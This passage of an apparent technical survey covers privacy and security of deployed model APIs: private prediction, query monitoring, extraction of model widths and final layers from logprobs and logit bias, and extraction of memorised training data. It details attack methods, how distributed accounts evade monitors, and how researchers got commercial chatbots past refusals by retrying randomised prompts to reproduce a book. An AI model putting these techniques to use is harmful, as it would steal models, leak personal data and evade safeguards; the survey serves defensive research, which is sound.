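With 1,000 answers, the system is barely better than a random choice among the three diagnoses.

Dwork and Feldman proved that their basic scheme needs close to the minimum amount of data when some rule could label every case correctly. In most medical data, even the best rule makes mistakes, and the number of records the scheme needs to come within a margin α of that rule then grows as 1/α³. Halving the margin takes about eight times as many records, compared with about four times as many without privacy protection.

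In experiments on handwritten digits, *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) found that voting was the best way to make a small number of private predictions at ε = 1 and δ = 0, but a private training method did better beyond about 80 predictions. At δ = 0.00001, two private training methods were at least as good as voting for any number of predictions. For a service that expects heavy use, private training is usually the better choice if the operator can do it.

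### Private text from language models

Generated text uses up a privacy budget quickly because each token is a separate answer. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) report in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* that earlier methods could produce fewer than 10 synthetic examples at a reasonable level of privacy, while their method produces thousands. It divides the private texts into separate batches and prompts a language model once with each text in a batch to write something similar. For each new token, it limits the range of the logits, averages them across the batch, and draws one token from the result. One private text can shift the average only slightly, and the random draw provides the privacy, so the method doesn't need to add noise to the probabilities.

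With batches of 250 texts and the settings that Amin and colleagues found to work well, their formula allows about 87 such tokens per batch at ε = 1 and about 6,800 at ε = 10. Each text belongs to only one batch, so the privacy losses from different batches don't add up, and a larger private dataset yields more synthetic text.

Many tokens can be predicted without private data. The method also runs the model on a prompt without any private text, and uses that prediction whenever it is close enough to the one made with private text. In a test with structured film records at ε = 1, this raised the output from 94 records to 893, and the share in the correct format from 74 to 93 percent.

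The synthetic text was useful, but less useful than the original. An older language model sorted news articles into four topics with 24.8 percent accuracy when its prompt contained no examples. With 64 synthetic examples produced at ε = 1, it reached 78.7 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for 64 real ones. The largest collection, 200,000 synthetic reviews, required ε = 10. Less predictable text may be harder to generate privately. When *SynBench* (2025) tested a private generation method on PsyTAR, a medical dataset, about 90 percent of the tokens had to come from the private predictions before the text became coherent. The privacy budget ran out before the method had produced enough text to represent the dataset.

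A chatbot faces the same problem for as long as it is in use. One method, PMixED, fine-tunes several models on private text and moves their predictions closer to those of a public model. The more tokens it expects to generate, the closer it has to move them to stay within a fixed privacy budget. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's tests, PMixED kept at most 56 percent of the improvement the private data would otherwise have given, and only 1 to 3 percent by a million tokens.

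Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's alternative kept 98 percent at every length from 100 to a million tokens. They train 128 models on overlapping halves of the private data and secretly choose one as the real model. When all 128 would produce the same token, an attacker learns nothing from that token about which one is real, so it needs no noise. At the strictest setting, their guarantee caps a membership inference attack's success rate at 51.08 percent after a million tokens, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

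This is PAC privacy, a different guarantee from differential privacy. It limits what an attacker can infer when the secret is drawn at random in a known way, whereas differential privacy holds for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, including those with very unusual records. The tests used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards.

Operators can also put private records into a prompt as worked examples, which is called in-context learning. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) protects these examples on the assumption that each client sends only one query, but an attacker has no reason to stop at one. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) avoids this limit by adding the noise in advance. Its method runs a model on separate groups of private images and questions, limits the size of the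 model's internal activations for each group, averages them and adds noise once. It then inserts the noisy averages into the model whenever the model answers a query. Under differential privacy, further processing of a noisy result doesn't weaken the guarantee, so the guarantee holds for any number of queries. At ε = 1, accuracy on blind users' questions about photographs was 50 percent, compared with 55 percent without privacy and 35 percent without any examples.

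*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes a system that adds up the privacy loss from each query and halts when the total reaches a limit. The system counts each query's actual loss instead of the worst case, so if the average query causes a tenth of the worst-case loss, it can answer roughly ten times as many queries.

All users have to share such a budget. If every account had its own, an attacker with 100 accounts could combine the answers and exceed the intended limit a hundredfold. But one busy user can exhaust a shared budget for everyone.

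### Quotas and rate limits

Most operators limit queries without formal privacy accounting. A rate limit caps the number of queries in a given period, and a quota caps the total. At 100 queries a day, the boundary attack on image classifiers described above would take about 25 days per record, and the 108,200 queries needed to copy a small neural network would take almost three years.

An attacker with 1,000 accounts could make those 108,200 queries in just over a day. Using many false identities this way is called a Sybil attack. *ADAGE* (2025) suggests having a trusted third party verify users' identities, or making extra accounts more expensive. Both measures also inconvenience honest customers.

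Another approach makes it harder to combine the answers from different accounts. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, which are models that turn an input into a long list of numbers for other software to use. The defense transforms the numbers differently for each account. To pool the results, an attacker has to send some of the same inputs from several accounts and work out how to convert one account's numbers into another's, which takes extra queries and introduces errors. Scrambling labels or ordinary text this way would make them useless to the customer.

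### Looking for suspicious queries

Operators can also try to recognise an attack from its queries. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defence for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, compares each query with the kind of data the model normally receives. It keeps no record of who sent what, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't affect it. The approach is suited to detecting attacks that use artificial inputs, but it offers little protection against a membership inference attack that submits a real patient's record, which looks like any other patient's record.

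Other detectors look for patterns across many queries. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested them on real chatbot logs mixed with simulated campaigns to copy a model. Each campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account sent no more than a typical user, and monitors that examined accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. Khilar's monitors pooled the queries of all accounts and searched for groups whose topics had shifted in the same direction. They caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. When the campaigns also included ordinary users' prompts, the most robust monitor still caught them in 50 to 96 percent of weeks, but two others caught none.

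These campaigns were unusually easy to find because the attacker controlled between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts examined. When the share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attacker accounts would be 0.05 percent, though Khilar cites reports of real campaigns that used networks of thousands.

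The monitors also don't show why a group of accounts has changed topic. A customer using ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics problems triggered the monitors about as often as an attacker did. Khilar proves that if honest groups that behave exactly like the attacker appear in a fraction π of weeks, independently of other users, any detector with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attacker in at most α/π of weeks. If such groups appear in one week out of ten and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the detector can catch the attacker in at most 10 percent of weeks.

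Campaigns that avoided detection collected answers that were less useful for training a copy. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign, and those that escaped every detector improved it at most 42 percent as much as an easily detected campaign did. That result comes from one small model and one mathematics test. It also concerns copying, which takes thousands of queries on useful topics. Someone checking whether one patient's record was in the training data needs far fewer queries and may leave no pattern to detect.

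Pooling queries also creates a new leak. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) examined a defence against attackers who try to fool a classifier by sending many slightly altered copies of an image. The defence stores a fingerprint of every image any user submits and rejects new ones that are too similar. But anyone can then check whether an image has been submitted before by submitting it and seeing whether the system rejects it. In a test with 1,000 images that users had already submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, the researchers correctly determined which group every image belonged to. An outsider with a copy of a patient's scan could find out the same way whether a doctor had sent it to the service.

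Keeping a separate log for each user would stop this leak, but then the defence couldn't detect an attacker with several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, though they didn't test the idea. Sending alerts privately to a human reviewer, as Khilar recommends for the pooled monitors, would reveal less to an outsider than rejecting the query immediately. The provider would still have to collect and compare all its users' queries, and anyone who stole that log could read the queries directly.

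## What do token probabilities reveal about a language model?

A provider can limit the detail in each response as well as the number of queries. For a language model, one of the most revealing details is the list of logprobs, the logarithms of the token probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after researchers showed in 2024 how much these values reveal about a model.

### Why the logits follow a pattern

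To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector. The number d is the model's hidden width. The final layer then multiplies the hidden vector h by a table of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits z:

z = Wh

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden width. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it computes every list of 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. As a result, the model can't produce most lists of 32,000 logits.

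Suppose the hospital's assistant has a width of 1, and the weights in its final layer are 3 for diabetes, 2 for asthma and 0 for gout. If the hidden value is 1, the logits are 3, 2 and 0, as in the earlier example. If it is 2, they are 6, 4 and 0, and if it is −1, they are −3, −2 and 0. The logits always keep the ratio 3:2:0, so every list of logits the model can produce lies on a single line in three-dimensional space. Similarly, all the lists that a model with width d can produce lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the much larger space of possible lists.

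An attacker with enough complete lists of logits can find the model's width, d, by counting how many of the lists are independent of one another, which is the rank of the matrix they form. The first d lists will normally be independent, but every later list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Logprobs work almost as well as logits, because the two differ only by a constant shared across each list, which the attacker can remove by subtracting the list's average.

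Rounding errors blur the count because they keep any real list from being an exact sum of others. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the last real direction. For five of the six open models tested, this gave the correct width to within about one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and further checks showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

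The same calculation recovers the final layer, but not uniquely. In the hospital's model, weights of 6, 4 and 0 with a hidden value of 0.5 give the same logits as weights of 3, 2 and 0 with a hidden value of 1. More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix G,

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

The attacker can find WG for some G, but cannot tell which G it is. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly from a standard transformer's logits alone.

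### How logit bias defeats a top-K limit

When Carlini and colleagues did their work, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But callers could add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of as many as 300 tokens, enough to bring almost any token into the top five.

Adding a bias to one token changes the logprobs of all of them, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. But the differences between logprobs still match the differences between logits, apart from the bias itself. If B is the bias on token i, y_i is its new logprob, and y_R is the new logprob of a reference token R with no bias, then

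z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

In the hospital example, when the caller adds 5 to gout's logit to bring it into the top two, the API returns −0.170 for gout and −2.170 for diabetes. The difference is 2, and subtracting the bias of 5 gives −3, so gout's original logit was 3 below that of diabetes.

A top-5 API can return four new tokens and the reference token per response. Listing the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. An attacker who only wants the model's width, d, needs far fewer, because logits for slightly more than d tokens are enough to count the independent directions.

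The pattern in the logits also lets an attacker obtain later lists with fewer queries. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) point out that once an attacker has d independent lists, where d is the model's width, the logits of about d tokens determine the rest of any new list. For a model with a width of 4,096, a complete list then takes about 800 queries instead of 25,000. One attacker could collect the first d lists and publish them for others to use.

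A smaller K slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. A caller can still lower the logit of an unseen token and observe how much the top token gains. In the hospital example, lowering gout's logit by 1 raises diabetes from 70.5 to 72.1 percent. Gout's original probability was therefore

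(1 − 0.705/0.721) / (1 − 1/e) = 0.035

or 3.5 percent. The gain is tiny for a rare token, so this method is much less precise.

Even an API that returns no logprobs can leak them through logit bias. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and searched for the smallest bias that makes a given token win. In the hospital example, gout overtakes diabetes when its bias passes 3, which is the gap between their logits. Each query halves the range in which that threshold can lie. Carlini and colleagues sped this up by testing many tokens at once:

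| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Withholding the logprobs thus made the attack about 15 times as long, while the logit bias setting kept it possible.

### What the attacks recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models that were available in January 2024. They found the width of all five, which OpenAI confirmed. They extracted the final layer of only the two oldest models and estimated what it would cost to do the same for the other three.

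| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was at most 0.0007 after the researchers chose the best-fitting G. In their tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02. The researchers deleted the stolen layers afterwards and agreed not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

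Finlayson and colleagues, working independently, published an estimate for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 lists and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. But they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted responses can only raise the count. The guess is plausible but uncertain, since the width of babbage-002, for instance, is not a power of two. They also suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, which is even less certain because it also assumes the usual relation between width and size.

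The practical harm from these attacks seems to have been small. The final layer of LLaMA 7B contains about 131 million weights, or 2 percent of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers below. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer. Their main concern was that someone could extract exact parameters from a commercial model at all, since others might find ways to extract more.

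Customers could use the same leak to check whether a provider had switched models. Finlayson and colleagues found that the subspace distinguishes even neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during one training run. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that needs much less data and detects small updates from the logprobs of single-token replies. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that attackers can also use the subspace to help recover hidden prompts.

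### What rounding gives away

An attacker can learn something from a single response without logit bias. Computers store numbers in formats of different precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Formats with fewer bits save memory and time but can represent fewer values.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026), worked out which number format a model uses for its logits. Suppose a very coarse format allows only multiples of 0.25, and the logits for three tokens are 3.00, 2.25 and 0.50. Softmax subtracts 3.441 from each, giving logprobs of −0.441, −1.191 and −2.941. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but adding 3.441 to each restores the original logits. The attacker doesn't know this constant, so the method searches for one that makes all the logprobs fit the format. With 20 logprobs, a coarse format is very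 unlikely to fit by chance. Real formats are less regular, because the gaps between allowed values widen as the numbers get larger, but the same principle applies.

The results suggest that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. A competitor learns little from this, since a model can use different formats in different layers. But knowing the logit format could help a customer notice that a provider had switched to cheaper, less precise computation.

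Rounding can also leak the constant shared by all the logits, which is the only thing about them that logprobs normally hide. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no caller could detect it in exact arithmetic. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) presents a way to detect such shifts from the chosen tokens alone.

Their method depends on the widening gaps between allowed values. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits, so that it can store 9.74 but must round 10.04 to 10.0. One model gives two tokens logits of 9.50 and 9.00. Another gives them 9.20 and 8.70, so the probabilities are identical. A caller adds 0.50 to the first token and 1.04 to the second:

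| | First token | Second token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with logits 9.50 and 9.00 | 10.0 | 10.04, rounded to 10.0 | tie |
| Model with logits 9.20 and 8.70 | 9.70 | 9.74 | second token wins |

If the software breaks ties in favour of the first token, the two models answer differently. The caller can work out the original logits by choosing biases carefully.

Chen and Gong tested this on a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, running on three common serving programs. They recovered the exact logits of a pair of tokens for all 128 inputs on each program, using about 119 queries per input on average. On a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens, they combined these values with relative logits to reconstruct the final layer, including a component they could not have recovered from relative logits alone. They ran all the models themselves, so the results don't show that any commercial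 service has the same weakness. A service whose calculations vary slightly between queries would be harder to attack.

The software can fix this by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the caller's bias, so that models differing only by a shared constant start from the same numbers. This removed every difference that Chen and Gong had observed between shifted versions of the same logits, but it doesn't hide the relative logits. The subtraction changed none of the chosen tokens in 9,216 tests with random biases, although it changed some results when two tokens were almost exactly tied.

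### Defences and what they cost users

Removing logit bias would stop the attacks that depend on it, but developers use it to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers, steer its style or imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues warn that unrestricted temperature and top-K settings might leak logits in other ways.

They suggest that a provider could replace logit bias with a block-list, which lets callers ban tokens but not adjust their chances. This preserves one common use, and they think it prevents the attack, but that depends on how the API applies the bans. If it recalculates its top-K list after each ban, banning "asthma" in the hospital example brings "gout" into the top two. By banning more tokens while keeping "diabetes" as a reference, a caller could read logprobs for the whole vocabulary. The provider therefore needs to limit the number of banned tokens to well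 below the model's width, or calculate the logprobs before applying the bans.

A provider can offer both logit bias and logprobs but refuse requests that use them together. Developers can still use logit bias to control the output or logprobs to examine it, but they cannot see how a bias changes the probabilities. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper when a caller could combine the two, so the restriction makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it.

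Adding enough random noise to the logits would also prevent the attack, but it makes the logprobs less accurate for everyone. Carlini and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on how much noise a provider would need. If each response had fresh noise, an attacker could reduce it by averaging the results of repeated queries, as with a classifier's scores.

The provider can also disguise the width by adding extra columns to W and filling the matching places in the hidden vector with random numbers. If the extra weights are small enough, they change the logits only slightly, but they add directions that look real to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. The disguise has little effect on users, but it mainly protects only the width.

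A provider designing a new model could remove the pattern itself. One way is to split the final layer into two parts with a nonlinear step between them, and to make the intermediate list of numbers longer than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second part alone would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary final layer of width 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues mention other designs that avoid the bottleneck, but they all require training a new model.

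Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt. The limit must not depend on the model's true width, or anyone who discovered the limit could infer the width. The provider would also have to track prompts across accounts, which raises the privacy problems described in the previous section.

Finlayson and colleagues doubted that providers needed any of these defences. They argued that customers gain more from being able to check which model they are using than providers lose from revealing its width.

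### How much a top-K list hides

A top-K list hides much more without logit bias. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much uncertainty remains after one response.

They began with an API that returns the raw logits of the K most likely tokens. The caller knows that no other token has a logit above τ, the lowest logit on the list. At one extreme, the V − K hidden tokens have almost no probability between them. At the other, each has a logit of exactly τ, and their combined probability is

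U_K = (V − K)exp(τ) / [Z_A + (V − K)exp(τ)]

where Z_A is the sum of exp(logit) over the K tokens on the list. Nie and colleagues proved that U_K is also the largest total variation distance between any two sets of probabilities that fit the response. Total variation distance is the most that two sets of probabilities can disagree about the chance of any group of tokens. It is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common.

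Suppose the top three logits are 5, 3 and 1. Then Z_A is 148.4 + 20.1 + 2.7 = 171.2, and exp(τ) is 2.718. With a vocabulary of 10, the seven hidden tokens can add at most 19.0, so U_K is 19.0/190.2, or about 0.10. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the hidden tokens can add up to 271,820, and U_K is 0.999. The caller then knows almost nothing about the probabilities, because the many hidden tokens, each unlikely, could together outweigh the top three.

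Logprobs remove most of this uncertainty. They convert directly into probabilities, and the hidden tokens must account for whatever remains of the 100 percent. If the hidden tokens in the second example add 10 to the total, the top three have a combined probability of 171.2/181.2, or 94.5 percent. The caller then knows that the hidden tokens share the other 5.5 percent, but not how it is divided among them, so the uncertainty falls from 0.999 to 0.055.

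Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The average U_K was 0.984 for a top-5 list, 0.908 for a top-20 list and 0.809 for a top-100 list. When the API returned logprobs, the uncertainty for a top-20 list averaged 0.176. This figure is more relevant to commercial APIs that return logprobs, such as OpenAI's.

An attacker who knows which open model a company started from might narrow the range further by assuming that fine-tuning changed the hidden logits only slightly. A strict form of this assumption reduced the average U_K from 0.908 to 0.492. But fine-tuning had changed the test model's logits by much more than the strict form allows, so the lower figure wasn't valid for that model.

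These limits apply to each response separately, so they are consistent with the 2024 attacks, which used logit bias to uncover the hidden tokens and compared many responses to find the pattern they shared. Nie and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by combining top-K lists without logit bias.

### Copying abilities

Knowing a model's token probabilities is different from being able to do what the model does. To test this, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They then tried to transfer this gain to a second copy of the original model (the "student") using different kinds of output from the fine-tuned model (the "teacher").

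| What the student learned from | Student's accuracy (%) | Share of the gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General text, with nothing from the teacher | 7.4 | 8 |
| Top-K values on mathematics problems | 8.8 | 12 |
| All logits on mathematics problems | 26.9 | 56 |
| Solutions written by the teacher | 43.0 | 96 |

The top-K values helped little more than ordinary training on general text. Complete logits helped much more, but 2,000 written solutions transferred nearly all of the gain. The logits covered only the next token at positions in prompts the researchers supplied, so the student got no examples of the teacher working through a problem. A caller could get such examples by repeatedly requesting logits, picking a token and adding it to the prompt, but this amounts to generating text.

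Matching the teacher's probabilities more closely didn't always help. When the researchers used general text instead of mathematics problems, a simple method that copied only the top-K values recovered 28 percent of the gain, even though it left the student's overall probabilities further from the teacher's than those of a student trained without the teacher. A more elaborate top-K method matched the probabilities much better but recovered only 7 percent. With the simple method, the student's most likely token matched the teacher's more often, which may explain the method's advantage.

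The results also depended on the task. For a similar model fine-tuned to write short programs, top-K values recovered 46 percent of the gain and complete logits 44 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training on programs the teacher wrote recovered all of it. A top-K limit therefore gives no consistent protection against copying, and hiding all logits still leaves the teacher's output, the most effective training data, available. The models were small, and the student started from the same model as the teacher, which probably made copying easier than it would be for a competitor with a different model.

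### Which APIs still return logprobs?

Google's newest models appear to have stopped returning token log probabilities (logprobs). In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that logprobs worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply in the thread, which was online by August, confirmed that the change was intentional and that Gemini 3.x models no longer return logprobs. Older comparison tables that list Gemini as offering the top 20 logprobs are out of date for these models.

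According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page, as of November 2026, callers can request up to 20 logprobs per token and set logit biases from −100 to 100. If the chosen token isn't among the 20 most likely, the API returns −9999.0 instead of its real logprob. OpenAI warns that support for these settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which produce a reasoning trace before they answer.

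*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support logprobs. Yet developers in the thread obtained logprobs for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives often failed, although one developer later received 20 from GPT-5.4. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that logprobs worked with reasoning turned off, but not when the request also required the answer in a fixed format.

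If the same rule still holds, OpenAI's strongest models are less likely to return logprobs than its lighter ones. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 and for the GPT-6 family, users can turn reasoning off in GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither guide makes clear whether turning reasoning off makes logprobs available. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which did return logprobs, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

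The change has a drawback for developers. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one described losing a measure of confidence in the model's answers after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

The slower attacks also remain possible without logprobs if callers can still set a logit bias. *Temperature in GPT-5 models* includes a user's tests in which gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not requests for logprobs. OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown in July 2026.

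## Can a model that returns only text still leak its training data?

Even if a provider withholds all logprobs, the model's replies may contain text from its training data. Training raises the probability of each token in the training text, given the tokens before it. From most passages, the model learns only general patterns of language. For some passages, the probabilities rise so far that the model can reproduce the text word for word, which researchers call memorization.

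*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test for memorization. A researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The chance of an exact match is the product of those 50 tokens' probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90 percent chance, it would produce the whole continuation only 0.5 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the chance of an exact match is at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. A model almost never reaches that level on training text it hasn't memorized.

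### What repeated requests add

A chance of 0.1 percent sounds negligible, but an attacker can send the same prompt many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.001 chance of revealing a secret on each try, the chance that it does so at least once is 9.5 percent after 100 tries, 63 percent after 1,000, and 99 percent after about 4,600. An attacker seeking a credit card number doesn't need the model to produce it reliably, because there are other ways to check which answer is real.

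Repeating a prompt helps an attacker only if the answers vary. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Most published tests of memorization use greedy decoding, and *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows what they miss. In one example, the correct token was the model's first choice at every position but one, where it was the second choice. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never got back to the passage. Random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time.

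Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the public Enron email collection on open models that had trained on them. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 percent of the passages. With sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the share an attacker could obtain with enough tries rose to 9.04 percent. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 percent. Lucky guesses explain little of this extraction, because the models hardly ever reproduced emails from a different collection that they hadn't trained on, even after hundreds of thousands of tries.

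The choice of decoding method therefore depends on how persistent the attacker is. Greedy decoding reveals the model's most strongly memorized passages on the first request, but repeating the request reveals nothing more. Sampling reveals fewer passages at first but more over many requests. With Pythia 2.8B, an attacker needed more than 17 tries per passage before sampling gave an even chance of extracting as many passages as greedy decoding did in one. A strict quota makes sampling safer for a single prompt, though an attacker can also vary the prompt.

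### Personal data and whole books

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from their training data. Given the text that came before each item, Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6 percent of the items exactly, while the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 percent. Models also memorized more as training went on.

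An attacker may not need the preceding text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent the open model GPT-J-6B an empty email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails, which were part of the model's training data. The researchers checked each address against that data because a language model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one. An attacker without the training data needs another way to tell real addresses from invented ones.

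These are all open models without a commercial service's safeguards. Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests and may also filter the output. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got past such protections in an early version of ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts. The longest exact passage they recovered was just over 4,000 characters long.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far more from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked for the continuation, and then kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

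| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused it, but complied after the researchers tried many random variations, with Claude taking 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 taking 5,179. Repeated tries therefore raise the chance of getting past a refusal, just as they raise the chance of extracting memorized text. GPT-4.1 also stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it may have memorized more, since it sometimes refused a request and later granted the identical one.

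The researchers extracted much less from most of the books they tried, typically under 10 percent. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, and none of the models could continue even its opening. When they repeated the procedure in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, it still worked on some of the systems.

Famous books are an extreme case because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia was more likely to reproduce phone numbers that appeared more often in its training data. A model is therefore much less likely to reproduce a patient's letter that appears once on the web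 than a passage from *Harry Potter*.

### Counting the queries an attacker needs

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, propose measuring this risk by the attacker's costs. They call an API (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to make it produce any protected run of l tokens. If p is the chance of extracting the most exposed passage in one try, then

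b = −log₂ p

If the model has a 0.001 chance of reproducing a passage, b is about 10, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At b = 32, the attacker would need about 4.3 billion queries. If the model reproduces a passage every time, b is 0.

The chance p depends on the decoding settings, so Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the best possible ones. If the correct token ranks third, two other tokens are at least as likely, so no temperature can give it more than a one-in-three chance. An attacker can approach that limit by restricting the model to its top three tokens and raising the temperature until all three are about equally likely. If the correct tokens in a five-token passage rank 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, the chance of extracting the passage is at most 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. Real attackers would do worse, because they don't know the ranks and can't usually change the settings for each token.

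The definition concerns an attacker who wants one particular passage. An attacker who would accept any protected passage has an easier task. If there are a million protected passages and each takes at least 4.3 billion queries to extract, the guaranteed minimum for extracting any one of them falls to about 4,300 queries.

### Why limits on membership inference don't limit extraction

Membership inference depends on how much a record changed the model's behaviour, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text, whatever the reason. If the probability of a passage rises a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, the passage is still hard to extract. A rise from 40 to 42 percent is proportionally much smaller, but the model then produces the passage almost every other time. Developers often treat resistance to membership inference, or a guarantee of differential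 privacy, as evidence that a model won't repeat its training data, but Liu and colleagues argue that this confuses the two quantities.

The same distinction appears in the bound that differential privacy places on reconstruction. Let p₀ be the chance of guessing a passage without access to the trained model, and p₁ the chance with access. Then

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

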